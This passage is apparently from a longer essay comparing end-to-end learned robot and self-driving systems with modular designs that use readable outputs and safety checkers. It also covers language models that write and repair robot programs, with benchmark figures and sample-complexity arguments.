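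Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model, released in April, that performs a wide range of dexterous tasks as well as models fine-tuned for each one do. It can also combine skills in ways its training data didn't contain. For example, it used unfamiliar kitchen appliances and folded laundry on a robot that had no laundry recordings. In October the company opened its models to other firms, and its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) lists some early results. In Utah, a wheel loader with nobody inside scoops material into a dump truck on a commercial job. A start-up called Almond spent four days training a two-armed robot to smooth the rough edges off spacers used in its own assembly. These firms still collect demonstrations, train, test and use the failures to decide what to record next. This process resembles the replacement loop in the previous section, but there are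 no scripted modules to replace.

Generalist's GEN-1 belongs to the same family. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presented a Google DeepMind model that controls a humanoid from its feet to its fingertips and lets several robots work together. *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model's dexterity still lagged. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the next version, with dexterity and reliability among its main aims.

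Driving is further along. By June 2026, according to Elluswamy, Tesla's robotaxis were carrying passengers without a driver in Austin, Houston and Dallas, and 1.3 million customers' cars had its self-driving software. He said the first version shipped to China had no Chinese training data but still handled narrow mountain roads, where it once reversed a long way to let another car pass. He also said that, over 10 billion miles, cars using the software were twice as safe as cars driven by people with automatic safety features on. In customers' cars a person can still take over, so this figure measures the software and the driver together, and drivers may use the software more on easy trips. The robotaxis are better evidence that the network can drive alone, though only in three cities.

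### How far the Bitter Lesson applies

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, objecting that learned systems are full of human design. Convolutional networks, which made image recognition work, apply the same filters across the whole picture because their designers knew that an object can appear anywhere in it. People also choose the architecture, the training procedure and the data. He thinks that learning moves human effort elsewhere without removing it, and that a fair comparison would count all the resources each solution needs.

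Networks trained end to end can still contain hand-designed structure. The vision network in Levine's robot had a hand-designed layer that turned each filter's response into one image position. With that layer, the network's average error in locating the target was 1.3 cm, compared with 4.75 cm for a more standard design that learned this step. Wayve's system may also include hand-chosen structure. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that combining rules with an end-to-end network often gives "the worst of both worlds". But he also said that Wayve can't rely on more data alone to make its cars safe and has to design safety into the architecture. Understanding AI found a "safety expert sub-system" in the company's diagram.

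Still, Brooks's point doesn't show that all human effort is equally useful. Code for puddles helps only with puddles, while a layer that finds positions helps with every task that depends on where things are, and a trigger that collects rare events can supply examples for years. Sutton also allowed for some structure, noting that modern vision networks keep convolution and a few built-in invariances. As he would expect, self-driving companies have since moved to transformers, the architecture behind language models, which build in even fewer assumptions about images.

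It is harder to say whether robots meet Sutton's conditions. He concedes that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, and his argument depends on computing power continuing to get cheaper. Brooks pointed out that a robot has to carry its computer, and in 2019 he put the power needed for a self-driving car's computing at 2,500 watts. Tesla's network now runs on the company's own chips in ordinary production cars, so the need to carry the computer has not ruled out this approach for driving.

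A bigger difficulty is that chess and Go programs could turn computing power into experience by playing millions of games, and a robot can do that only with a good simulator. Tesla trains its simulator on the same recordings as its driving network, but with the inputs and outputs swapped, so that it takes the recent past and an action and generates what all eight cameras would see next. Engineers can connect the two networks and let the driving network practise, or replay an old failure to check that new software avoids it. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that a perfect simulator would amount to solving self-driving. He also expects robots that handle objects to take longer, partly because data are harder to get and touch sensing is still poor. Goldberg pointed out that gripping is also hard to simulate.

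## The case for learned modules with fixed, readable boundaries

Kendall and Elluswamy would let training decide almost everything between the camera and the steering wheel. Several of their competitors agree that learned networks should do the driving, but want a few fixed points where engineers and other software can check the networks' work. These companies have plenty of data. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, drives millions of miles a week with nobody at the wheel. Goldberg expects learned parts to replace most of his scripts eventually, but Waymo expects to keep its structure however much data it collects, because the structure lets it test the system.

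Waymo's early cars ran many specialised models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for detecting when a light turned green. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by the company's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, calls this "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale. Waymo gradually merged the models into a few large networks, but decided against merging them into one.

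### How a Waymo car chooses a path

Waymo described the design in December 2025, in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. It works roughly like this:

1. A sensor fusion encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It produces a list of objects, along with embeddings, which are strings of numbers whose meaning comes from training.
2. A driving language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets the camera images more slowly. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, this model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route.
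3. A "world decoder" takes the output of both networks. It predicts what other road users will do, draws a detailed map and generates trajectories, the paths the car could follow.
4. A separate validation layer checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law before the car drives it.

Embeddings can carry details that nobody thought to list, such as the position of a pedestrian's arms. They also let the error signal flow backwards from the decoder into both earlier networks, so Waymo can train all three together. Like Guan and colleagues, Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo uses "end-to-end" to describe the training rather than the system's structure. In a podcast interview that Understanding AI quotes, he added that there was no consensus yet on whether the system should be a single component.

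The encoder's list of objects, their attributes and the elements of the road are in a form that people and ordinary software can read. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), in *Autonomous decisions*, describe a general way to get both kinds of output from one network, which is to give it two branches, one for driving and one for a readable model of the surroundings. In a simple version, the training loss is

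L = L_drive + λ·L_read,

where L_drive measures how bad the chosen action is, L_read measures how far the readable model is from the truth, and λ sets the balance. If λ is zero, nothing keeps the readable branch accurate. If λ is very large, the network spends its capacity on describing the scene instead of driving through it.

In the car, Waymo's validation layer can check trajectories against the readable outputs. The simulator can efficiently build realistic scenes from them, and they also provide clear feedback to the "Critic", a model that looks for bad driving in the logs. Engineers can test the encoder alone by comparing the objects it lists with those that were really there. The full model is too big for a car, so Waymo distils it into a smaller one with the same internal layout.

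### Why Waymo rejects a single network

In August 2026 Thirumalai told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, that Waymo had tried purely end-to-end systems and found they fell short of its "safety bar" at the scale on which it operates. He said this was because even the best models still hallucinate. A car cannot undo an action based on a hallucination, whereas a chatbot's user can ask again.

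Waymo has some experience to back this up. In 2024 it published EMMA, a research model based on Gemini that maps camera images directly to driving outputs, including a planned path. According to Understanding AI, EMMA handled complicated scenes well but had weak spatial reasoning and needed a lot of computing power. Dolgov said such a design makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy. EMMA is weaker evidence against Tesla's current network, a different model trained on far more driving. Thirumalai gave no test results comparing the two in his interview.

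Axios also pointed out that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with a 15-year head start. But Waymo's rivals have money at stake too. Wayve has raised $2.8 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), largely on the promise of a simpler approach.

Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, read the August post as a rebuke of Tesla, though it didn't name the company. Elon Musk's attack on Waymo in October was about the animals its cars had hit, as Price (2026) reported in *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’*. On architecture, Tesla and Wayve still argue that simple networks win as data and computing power grow, and that hand-chosen interfaces lose information. Tesla's driverless robotaxis in Texas are a more direct reply, since they show that a single network can carry passengers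 without a person at the wheel. They don't yet show that it can do so as safely as Waymo over hundreds of millions of miles.

The two designs are also more alike than the argument suggests. Tesla's cars show the driver a picture of the surrounding traffic, and Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz suspect that the network learns to produce this picture partly because doing so helps training. Wayve has a "safety expert sub-system". The bigger disagreement is over whether a separate system should use a network's readable outputs to overrule that network.

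### Three other ways to add a check

Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz run Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance chips and software to carmakers. They argue that structure adds some bias but removes a lot of variance. Bias is error from a design that can't represent everything that matters, and variance is error from learning too much from the particular training examples. An end-to-end system has to reduce its variance mainly with more data.

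Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz doubt that data alone will be enough to reach Mobileye's target with carmakers, which is one failure in 10 million hours of driving. If a system fails once in a million hours, and the failures come from 1,000 rare situations that each have a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in any hour, the company has to fix 900 of them. They estimate that this would take about three years, because a million cars driving an hour a day would meet one such situation a day.

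Their estimate is too low, because each fix makes the next failure rarer. After t days, a fraction e^(−t/1000) of the situations has still not come up, and this fraction takes about 2,300 days, or 6.3 years, to fall to a tenth. But Tesla's cars produce 500 years of driving a day, about 4.4 million hours. If all those hours were equally useful, Tesla would need less than a year and a half. Both figures assume that every fix works and breaks nothing else. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz admit that nobody knows how many rare situations there are, so the calculation doesn't settle whether data will be enough.

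Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes a system in which engineers develop perception, planning and control separately, and different sensors and algorithms compensate for each other's errors. According to Gasgoo's *C Talk*, Mobileye thinks end-to-end learning can be one of several parallel paths but isn't sufficient alone. The company writes its basic safety principles, called RSS (Responsibility-Sensitive Safety), into the system instead of training a network to learn them.

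A following-distance check shows why some rules need no learning. Suppose two cars travel at 15 metres per second, about 54 km/h. The rear car needs half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², while the front car might brake at 8 m/s². To avoid a collision, the rear car needs a gap of at least

15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 6) − 15²/(2 × 8) ≈ 12.2 metres.

A checker can reject any trajectory from the network that brings the car closer than the formula's minimum distance. Engineers can test the formula without any driving data, though they still have to choose the braking rates it uses.

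The chip maker NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end driver with a second system. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the learned model, Alpamayo, was trained from "camera-in to actuation-out", as quoted in Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026). *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) explains that one part of the model writes out its reasoning in words and another then generates steering and acceleration. That text may not reflect what determined the path.

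In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA runs a learned driver in parallel with a "classical safety stack". NVIDIA describes its guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions with their own perception. According to TechInformed, Huang said at the CES trade show in January 2026 that an evaluator switches to the "simpler, safer" stack when the system isn't very confident. The CLA's system only assists a human driver, who is a further backup. Potter reported in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that NVIDIA's robotaxi projects in Europe were not yet running as full commercial services in October 2026.

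General Motors has criticised putting guardrails around an end-to-end model. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that the guardrails make the model safer but leave engineers unable to see why it made a bad choice. GM's own design resembles Waymo's. GM trains its networks together, and a perception decoder produces readable tracks and maps for both the planner and the guardrails.

| Company | Main driver | What the check works from | What does the checking |
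|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | three networks trained together | readable outputs of the driving model, at least in part | a separate AI system enforcing physical limits and traffic law |
| Mobileye | learned modules in several parallel paths | a readable model of the surroundings | hand-written safety rules |
| NVIDIA | one end-to-end model | separate perception | rule-based functions and a classical driving stack |
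| GM | networks trained together | the same readable tracks and map the planner uses | rules on physics, drivable space and safety margins |

If the planner and the checker share one readable description of the road, engineers can trace a bad decision to a missing pedestrian or a misplaced lane. But the checker can miss the bad decision because of the same error. NVIDIA's separate perception makes shared mistakes less likely, though it does little to explain the learned driver's choices.

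### What Waymo's crash record can show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those places:

| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
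| Any airbag deployed | 82% | 357 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |

The percentages imply that Waymo had about three of the most serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. A standard 95% interval for a count that small runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The result for all injuries is more certain because it rests on about 180 crashes.

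The comparison has some limits. The benchmark covers all local drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, and excludes motorways. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day, which also affects crash rates. An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the overall finding. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile. Austin was the exception, with a higher crash rate than human drivers.

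Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz cite Waymo as evidence that an engineered system can be accurate enough for safe driving. Waymo's record supports that claim and shows that readable structure doesn't have to make a car drive badly. It doesn't show that the structure made Waymo's cars safe, because Waymo also uses lidar and radar, detailed maps, a large simulator and the Critic, all of which Thirumalai credits in the ten lessons. Tesla differs from Waymo on several of these at once, so even a fair comparison of their crash rates couldn't isolate the effect of the architecture.

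The miles also come from many versions of the software. Tsui (2026) reports in *ML at Waymo* that the total was more than 170 million miles by the end of 2025, so Waymo drove roughly 100 million of its miles in the next six months. Waymo publishes crash figures by city and type, but not by software version.

A more useful test would measure the validation layer directly. Waymo could simulate the trajectories that the layer rejected and count the collisions, then do the same for what the cars did instead. The first count would show how many crashes the layer prevents, and the second would show whether its interventions cause any, for example through sudden braking.

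### What a checker can miss

A checker can only act on the information it receives. Suppose a lorry ahead carries a ladder that sticks out three metres behind it, and the readable output represents the lorry as a box ending at the bumper. The checker from the earlier example measures a gap of 13 metres and approves the trajectory, because it needs only 12.2 metres. The real gap is 10 metres. The embeddings may contain the ladder, so the planner could still avoid it, but if it doesn't, the checker won't catch the mistake.

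This limits how much safety a checker can add. Let p be the number of dangerous trajectories the driving model proposes per million miles, s the share in which the danger is missing from the checker's input, and c the fraction of the others that the checker catches. The number that get through is

p × [s + (1 − s)(1 − c)].

If the readable outputs reveal every dangerous trajectory (s = 0) and the checker catches 99% of those revealed (c = 99%), it cuts dangerous trajectories by a factor of 100. If the outputs fail to reveal 10% of them (s = 10%), the same checker cuts them only about ninefold, and a perfect checker would cut them only tenfold. Improving the rules therefore soon matters less than adding the missing information to the outputs.

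Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz accept that a readable model of the road "might not be rich enough", and suggest adding a subsystem that skips it. That subsystem could react to the ladder, but engineers would lose the readable explanation for its reaction. NVIDIA's separate perception should also help if the car hands over control at the right time. A switch that depends on the learned driver's confidence will fail when that driver is confidently wrong. This is probably one reason NVIDIA wants guardrails combined with good estimates of uncertainty.

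Missing information can also make a checker block a good decision. When a police officer waves cars through a red light, a strict traffic-law check would block the driving language model's correct decision to go. Waymo's validation layer is an AI system, which may help it handle such exceptions. But if the validation layer and the planner rely on the same language model to interpret the officer's hand signal, a misreading will affect both.

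## The case for letting a language model write the scripts

Goldberg, Waymo and Mobileye all keep some hand-written code, and much of the case against scripts is the labour of writing, debugging and maintaining them.

A newer group of roboticists has a language model write the scripts. People can still read the scripts and test them one routine at a time, and nobody has to collect thousands of hours of demonstrations first. If a model can write a script in a few hours and rewrite it after each failure, the main objection to scripting, the labour it takes, is much weaker. Goldberg himself has worked on this with Fu and colleagues, and with Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) on *ASPIRE*, a system that writes and repairs robot programs.

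### From a single attempt to a repair loop

In Code as Policies (2023), Jacky Liang and colleagues gave a language model an instruction and a few worked examples, and the model wrote Python. These programs called perception functions to locate objects, standard numerical libraries to do the geometry and control primitives to move the arm, according to the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026). *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports that if a program used a function that didn't exist yet, the model wrote that too.

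For the mug, such a program might look like this:

```python
def put_mug_on_shelf(spot):
    for attempt in range(3):
        mug = find("mug")                    # bottom and top points, in metres
        grasp = best_grasp(mug)
        move_to(grasp.above(0.10))
        move_to(grasp)
        close_gripper()
        if finger_gap() < 0.003:             # the fingers closed on air
            open_gripper()
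            continue
        turn = rotation_to_vertical(mug.top - mug.bottom)
        move_to(spot.above(0.05), turn)
        lower_until_contact(max_force=2.0)   # newtons
        open_gripper()
        return is_upright(find("mug"))
    return False
```

The functions `find`, `best_grasp` and `lower_until_contact` are primitives, and some may contain learned networks. The model supplies the order of the calls, the geometry, the 3 mm threshold and the decision to try again.

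A first draft would probably lack the check for an empty gripper. That was a serious problem in Code as Policies because the model had only one attempt at writing the program. The program could react to sensors while it ran, but the model received no feedback if the program failed. In a comparison by Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAware*, Code as Policies succeeded 70% of the time on one set of tabletop tasks but averaged 7.6% over ten sets.

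The agents of 2026 keep working after the first failure. Applied to the mug, ASPIRE's loop would go roughly like this:

1. **Write.** The model reads the instruction, the descriptions of the primitives and any useful notes from earlier tasks, then writes a program.
2. **Run.** The program runs on 10 to 25 simulated practice scenes, with the mug in different places.
3. **Read the trace.** For every primitive call, the harness records the inputs, the outputs and camera images from just before and just after. These might show a good estimate of the mug's position, followed by fingers closing beside the handle.
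4. **Repair.** The model changes the faulty routine and runs the program again.
5. **Freeze.** When the program does well enough or the budget runs out, Lu and colleagues test the final version on scenes the model hasn't practised on.
6. **Reuse.** The model writes a short note on the failure and the fix. A second agent has to reproduce the success before the note enters a shared library.

In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a simulated robot found a radio on a table but kept failing to drive up to it. The trace showed that the vision system had returned a usable position, but the planner was returning errors because its destination was within about 20 cm of the table's edge, inside the safety margin. The model wrote a routine that tries several directions of approach, and this was saved in the library as advice for any object near an obstacle.

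The traces seem to matter a lot. Lu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write programs for LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated household tasks with altered layouts and instructions. Adding the software that records traces and reruns repaired programs raised average success from 14% to 62%. Success reached 72% when the model also proposed several programs in each round and built on the best ones, which makes the model less likely to keep patching one bad plan.

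The notes also helped on a real two-armed robot of a different make. With them, the robot lifted a soda can in 19 of 20 trials instead of 13, and the model used almost 90% fewer tokens to get its first working program. On a drawer task, the model succeeded in 11 of 20 trials with the notes but never produced a working program without them.

### How much work the primitives were doing

Early results of this kind are hard to interpret, because a primitive that stacks objects in order already contains most of the task. Fu and colleagues built CaP-X to measure how much the model contributes. In March 2026 they reported tests of 12 models on seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object from one arm to the other. Each task had 100 trials at each of four levels of help:

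| Level | Primitives | Where object positions come from | Usage examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high-level | the simulator's exact record | no |
| 2 | high-level | camera and depth images | no |
| 3 | low-level | camera and depth images | yes |
| 4 | low-level | camera and depth images | no |

Average success fell at every step from level 1 to level 4, and crashed programs account for only part of the drop. The first step makes perception harder and the last removes the examples, so neither provides much evidence about primitives. The step from level 2 to level 3 is more informative, because success fell even though the models gained examples.

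Seven of the researchers, each with at least two years of robot programming experience, wrote programs for the same tasks with the same primitives. Their programs averaged 88.5%, and no model matched that at level 4. The comparison favoured the people, though, since they could test and debug their code while each model had a single attempt. When Fu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro feedback over several turns, it did better with low-level primitives than it had with high-level ones in one turn. Showing the models camera images between turns made them perform worse than text feedback alone, so the harness needed a second model to describe the images in words.

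Fu and colleagues also trained a small language model by reinforcement learning on the results of its own programs. Its success rate at stacking cubes rose from 4% to 44% in simulation, and from 12% to 76% on a real arm. The training changed only the language model and left the primitives as they were.

### What changed with stronger models

By October, *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) had tested Claude Opus 5 on the same seven tasks with hardly any primitives. The model got a terminal on the robot's computer, six short starter scripts and documentation for ROS 2, the standard software that programs use to read a robot's sensors and command its motors. The researchers asked it to identify the robot it was controlling, do the task and check the result in its own way.

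The model succeeded in 99.0% of trials. Chu and colleagues report a success rate of 82.6% for the human-written programs, lower than Fu's 88.5%, perhaps because they averaged only the level 4 scores. In 97% of its trials, the model wrote its own code to turn sensor data into measurements. In 60%, it wrote programs that adjusted or stopped a movement in response to sensor readings. To fit a nut over a peg, one such program moved down in seven short steps and read the force sensor after each.

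Chu and colleagues suggest that the custom interfaces in earlier systems made up for what the models couldn't do, and that robot control doesn't require them. Under this substitution hypothesis, a primitive such as "grasp the mug" stands in for an ability the model lacks, and it adds little and may get in the way once the model has that ability.

The most direct test comes from *Embodied Skill Bench* (2026), which ran four models on 100 altered LIBERO-PRO tasks. In one condition, a model controlled the arm through basic movement commands. In another, it could act only through a selection from 250 ready-made "skills". These are broader than scripted primitives, since they include learned policies, vision models and written advice. The paper also tested the strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, in a condition where it could use, change or ignore each skill.

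| Model | Own control | Supplied skills only | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11% | 63% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 43% | 62% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44% | 64% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92% | 61% | 85% |

All four models succeed on about 62% of tasks when they have only the skills, so the restriction helps a model whose own success rate is lower than that and hurts one whose rate is higher. The weakest model gains 52 points and the strongest loses 31. With a free choice, a model that always knew which route would work better on a given task should reach at least 92%. Astra reached 85%, which suggests that it sometimes chose badly. With 100 tasks run once each, that seven-point gap could be chance, but the 31-point loss is far too large to be.

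The point at which skills stop helping depends on which skills are supplied. A different set raised GPT-5.6 Sol to 77%, so better skills would move that point. The skills also saved time. Astra took 3.4 minutes per task with skills alone and 20.5 minutes without them.

Lu and colleagues tested the other half of the hypothesis by keeping the primitives fixed and changing the model. ASPIRE fitted the nut in 9% of trials with Opus 4.6 and in 100% with Opus 5.5. Chu and colleagues had blamed such failures on primitives that gave the programs no force readings. ASPIRE's later result weakens that explanation, because a better model succeeded with the same primitives.

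Systems with many primitives and systems with almost none now both score close to 100% on these tasks, so the benchmark can't show which design is better, though harder tasks might. On a set of simulated kitchen tasks, Chu's agent succeeded 39% of the time, while the best system that could call a learned policy reached 57%. That system had also practised on the tasks and could check in the simulator whether it had succeeded, which Chu's agent couldn't do.

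"Almost no primitives" also needs qualification, because ROS 2 gave the model ready-made motor controllers and a service for calculating joint angles, the product of decades of human engineering. The simulation paused while the model was thinking, and a trial counted as a success if the goal condition held at any moment, even if the object later fell over. Some of the programs would have driven the arm into the table. For real robots, Chu and colleagues want separate motion limits and emergency stops, similar to the checkers that Waymo and Mobileye put around their learned drivers.

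### Programs that run without the model

Chu's agent writes new code for every trial and decides what to do next as it goes. A real robot would have to wait while the model generates its response, and a mug can slide in the meantime. *ACE-CaP-0* (2026) avoids this by separating development from use. Claude Opus 5.5 writes and repairs a program for one task, then the ACE-CaP team freezes it, and the robot runs it with no model or person involved. The program still uses the cameras to compute new coordinates each time, but its rules don't change.

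The team tested eight tasks on a pair of real arms with three cameras. The tasks included plugging a charger into a socket, taking the cap off a bottle and packing a pair of shoes into a box. The frozen programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials, or 92.1%. The worst result was 25 out of 30, for packing bags of bread. Average times ranged from about one minute to two and a quarter minutes.

The model had help from people. It could ask for written advice, or for a demonstration in which someone moved the arms through the task by hand while the robot recorded their positions. It could also build a simulation to try out an idea. People could reset the scene at most ten times per task, not counting resets for demonstrations. To see which kinds of help mattered, the team developed the charger program in six ways:

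| Help available to the model | Success in 30 trials | Development time | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written advice on request | 60% | 5.9 hours | 0.86 million |
| Advice and videos of human hands, on request | 73% | 3.8 hours | 0.75 million |
| Advice and robot demonstrations, on request | 87% | 3.7 hours | 0.73 million |
| Advice and robot demonstrations, all at the start | 53% | 7.2 hours | 1.16 million |
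| Advice, robot demonstrations and simulation, on request | 100% | 2.6 hours | 1.09 million |
| Demonstrations first, then simulation only | 0% | 3.5 hours | 1.86 million |

The program developed in simulation never reached the socket on the real robot because it couldn't grasp the plug. Simulated images were cleaner than real ones, and the simulator left out the real depth camera's blind regions at close range. The model had spent ten rounds tuning its code to measurements that weren't available on the real robot. It avoided this sim-to-real gap when it could compare ideas in simulation and then check them on the real arms.

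The team developed only one program with each of the six methods. Thirty trials measure how reliable that program is, but a second program written the same way might have performed quite differently. The gap between 53% and 87% for the same advice and demonstrations, given at different times, may be partly luck. The explanation for the 0% result is more convincing because the team could see where the program went wrong.

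### What it costs, and who decides that it worked

The development hours are modest, but the team wants future studies to also count the effort of giving demonstrations. Model fees depend heavily on whether the program is frozen. Lu and colleagues estimate that ASPIRE spent about $12 per task with Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose programs then succeeded 98.8% of the time on new scenes. Opus 5, an older and more expensive model, cost $60 and reached 91%. A frozen program needs no further model fees, so $12 spread over 1,000 mugs comes to about a cent each.

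Chu's agent incurs its fees again on every trial. On a set of longer household tasks, each success cost $11 with Claude Fable 5.1, $19 with Opus 5 and $93 with Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 has the lowest price per token, but it failed three times out of four and took far more turns. Tasks that keep the model involved throughout can cost even more. GPT-6 Astra solved a Rubik's Cube on a real two-armed robot with ASPIRE, and its last and most efficient session cost $2.89 per face turn, or about $72 for 25 face turns over 77 minutes.

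It is often harder to find out whether a program worked. In simulation, the computer has the mug's exact position. With a real arm, a person has to look, or another model has to judge from the camera images. Li and colleagues report that the best of 13 such judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 on the FailBench test. Balanced accuracy is the average of the rates at which a judge recognises successes and failures.

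Suppose both rates are 77%, and an early draft of the mug program works 20% of the time. In 100 runs, the judge correctly accepts about 15 successes and wrongly accepts about 18 failures, so more than half of the runs it approves are failures. For a program that works 90% of the time, only about 3% of the approved runs are failures. The judge is therefore least useful early in development, when feedback on what went wrong matters most. Trying many programs makes the problem worse, because the one with the best score may be the one whose failures the judge accepts most often.

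The test for success can also be wrong. Chu and colleagues examined 413 of their agent's failures and found 98 in which the simulator's test for success either wasn't stated in the instruction or contradicted it. In 14 of the failed trials, the agent pulled a drawer open by 62 to 136 mm, but the test required more than 140 mm. Even if a language model writes the program, someone still has to decide how far the drawer must open.

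## How much data a hand-built structure saves

Language models have made scripts easier to write, but the main argument for using one is still that it saves data. Training picks one system from a family of candidates, and each example rules some of them out, so a smaller family needs fewer examples. In standard learning theory, reaching a failure rate of at most ε takes roughly VC/ε examples, where VC, the VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs that the family can sort into successes and failures in every possible way.

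A family of end-to-end networks with a VC dimension of 10,000 would need on the order of a million examples to get failures down to 1%. If hand-written geometry handles most of the task and the learned part has a VC dimension of only 100, it would need about 10,000. This is probably part of why Manuelli's mug arm needed only 117 labelled scenes: an ordinary optimiser, which had nothing to learn, worked out where the mug should go. These estimates come from a worst-case formula that leaves out constants and logarithms. The formula also assumes that the family contains a perfect system, which a hand-built structure can easily rule out.

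### Testing the parts instead of the whole

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) argue in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* that structure may save even more data in testing than in training. Mobileye's target, for example, is one failure in 10 million hours of driving. A car that fails twice as often still drives five million hours, on average, before its first failure, so a much shorter test can't distinguish it from a car that meets the target. To be 95% sure of meeting the target, a company would need about 30 million hours without a failure.

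Now suppose the car hits another vehicle only if its camera system and its radar system both miss it in the same hour. If the two fail independently, each can fail once in about 3,200 hours, because 3,200 × 3,200 is roughly 10 million. About 12,000 hours without a failure in either system would establish that, which is 2,500 times less driving. (The multiplication rule for the mug arm works the other way, since there a single failed step is enough to spoil the attempt.)

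Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua don't need full independence. They assume that

P(both fail) ≤ c × P(camera fails) × P(radar fails),

with c not much larger than 1. In their own example, three conditions each have a probability of about one in a million and c is 1.1, which puts the chance of all three at about one in 10¹⁸. Nobody could measure a rate like that directly.

The weak point is c, the number of times more likely the radar is to fail when the camera does. If c is 100, perhaps because both struggle with the same odd trailer, then both fail once in 100,000 hours, and a 12,000-hour test would probably end before that happened. Engineers can measure c directly only by counting joint failures, and confirming that it is close to 1 takes millions of hours, so they have to rely on physical reasoning instead. Sometimes that reasoning is good. For example, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out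 that a car in a dangerous position is usually close, and so easier to detect than the average car.

Their bound also has a leftover term for failures that happen while every module is working properly. They assume this term is almost zero, and their example of such a failure is a tyre exploding. But Elluswamy's puddle belongs in the term too, because a perception module that isn't designed to report puddles is working properly when it doesn't report one. Testing for failures of this kind takes as much driving as testing an end-to-end system.

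### When the final result teaches too little

For training, the clearest demonstration is a toy problem in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* by Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017). Each example has k small images, each showing one line that slopes up or down, and the network must say whether the number of downward lines is even or odd. When the team trained it with the correct slope for every image as well as the final answer, it learned the task within 2,500 training steps. When the team gave it only the final answer, it learned the task with one or two images per example but failed completely with three, even after 20,000 steps.

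The network fails because the final answer reveals nothing about the first image to a network that can't yet read the other two. While it is still guessing those, a correction is as likely to push it the wrong way as the right way. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a version of this for simplified inputs (random Gaussian numbers, with a linear rule deciding each label). The part of the gradient that depends on the rule to be learned is at most of order

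(√(k · ln d / d))^k,

where d is the number of inputs per image. For the 784 pixels in their images, leaving out constants, that is about 0.09 for one image, 0.017 for two and 0.004 for three.

The even-or-odd task is unusually hard because reading two of three images correctly is no better than guessing. In most robot tasks, partial accuracy helps, since a gripper that gets closer to the mug is more likely to pick it up. The successful method also needed someone to label every image, but it did not need separate modules. Levine's PR2 team similarly trained its vision layers to predict object positions before training the whole network.

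Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, ran an even simpler test, in which a module with 94 weights had to copy its input to its output through a narrow middle layer. Training one module was easy, but each module added to the stack multiplied the training time by about ten. With five modules, eight runs out of ten hadn't succeeded after a billion gradient computations. He then put the same modules on top of a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.3% accuracy. With two modules, only three runs in ten learned to recognise every digit, and with four, none learned anything.

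I would not treat the factor of ten as a general rule, and neither does Glasmachers, who calls the work a position paper and its central claim unproven. He also had no general method for training modules separately. Networks the size of today's VLAs do train end to end, so his narrow sigmoid layers probably explain much of the result.

Newer theory makes the comparison more exact for models that produce an answer in T steps. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that if the training data include every intermediate step, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on T, provided the rule for a single step has a finite VC dimension. If the data include only the final answers, the number can grow in proportion to T. But intermediate steps are not always worth learning. People can catch a ball without working out where it is, for example. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive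 Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a family of single-step rules that all give the same result as each other after two steps. Predicting the final result then takes no examples, while learning the single step can take arbitrarily many.

### A thousand motor commands or five primitive calls

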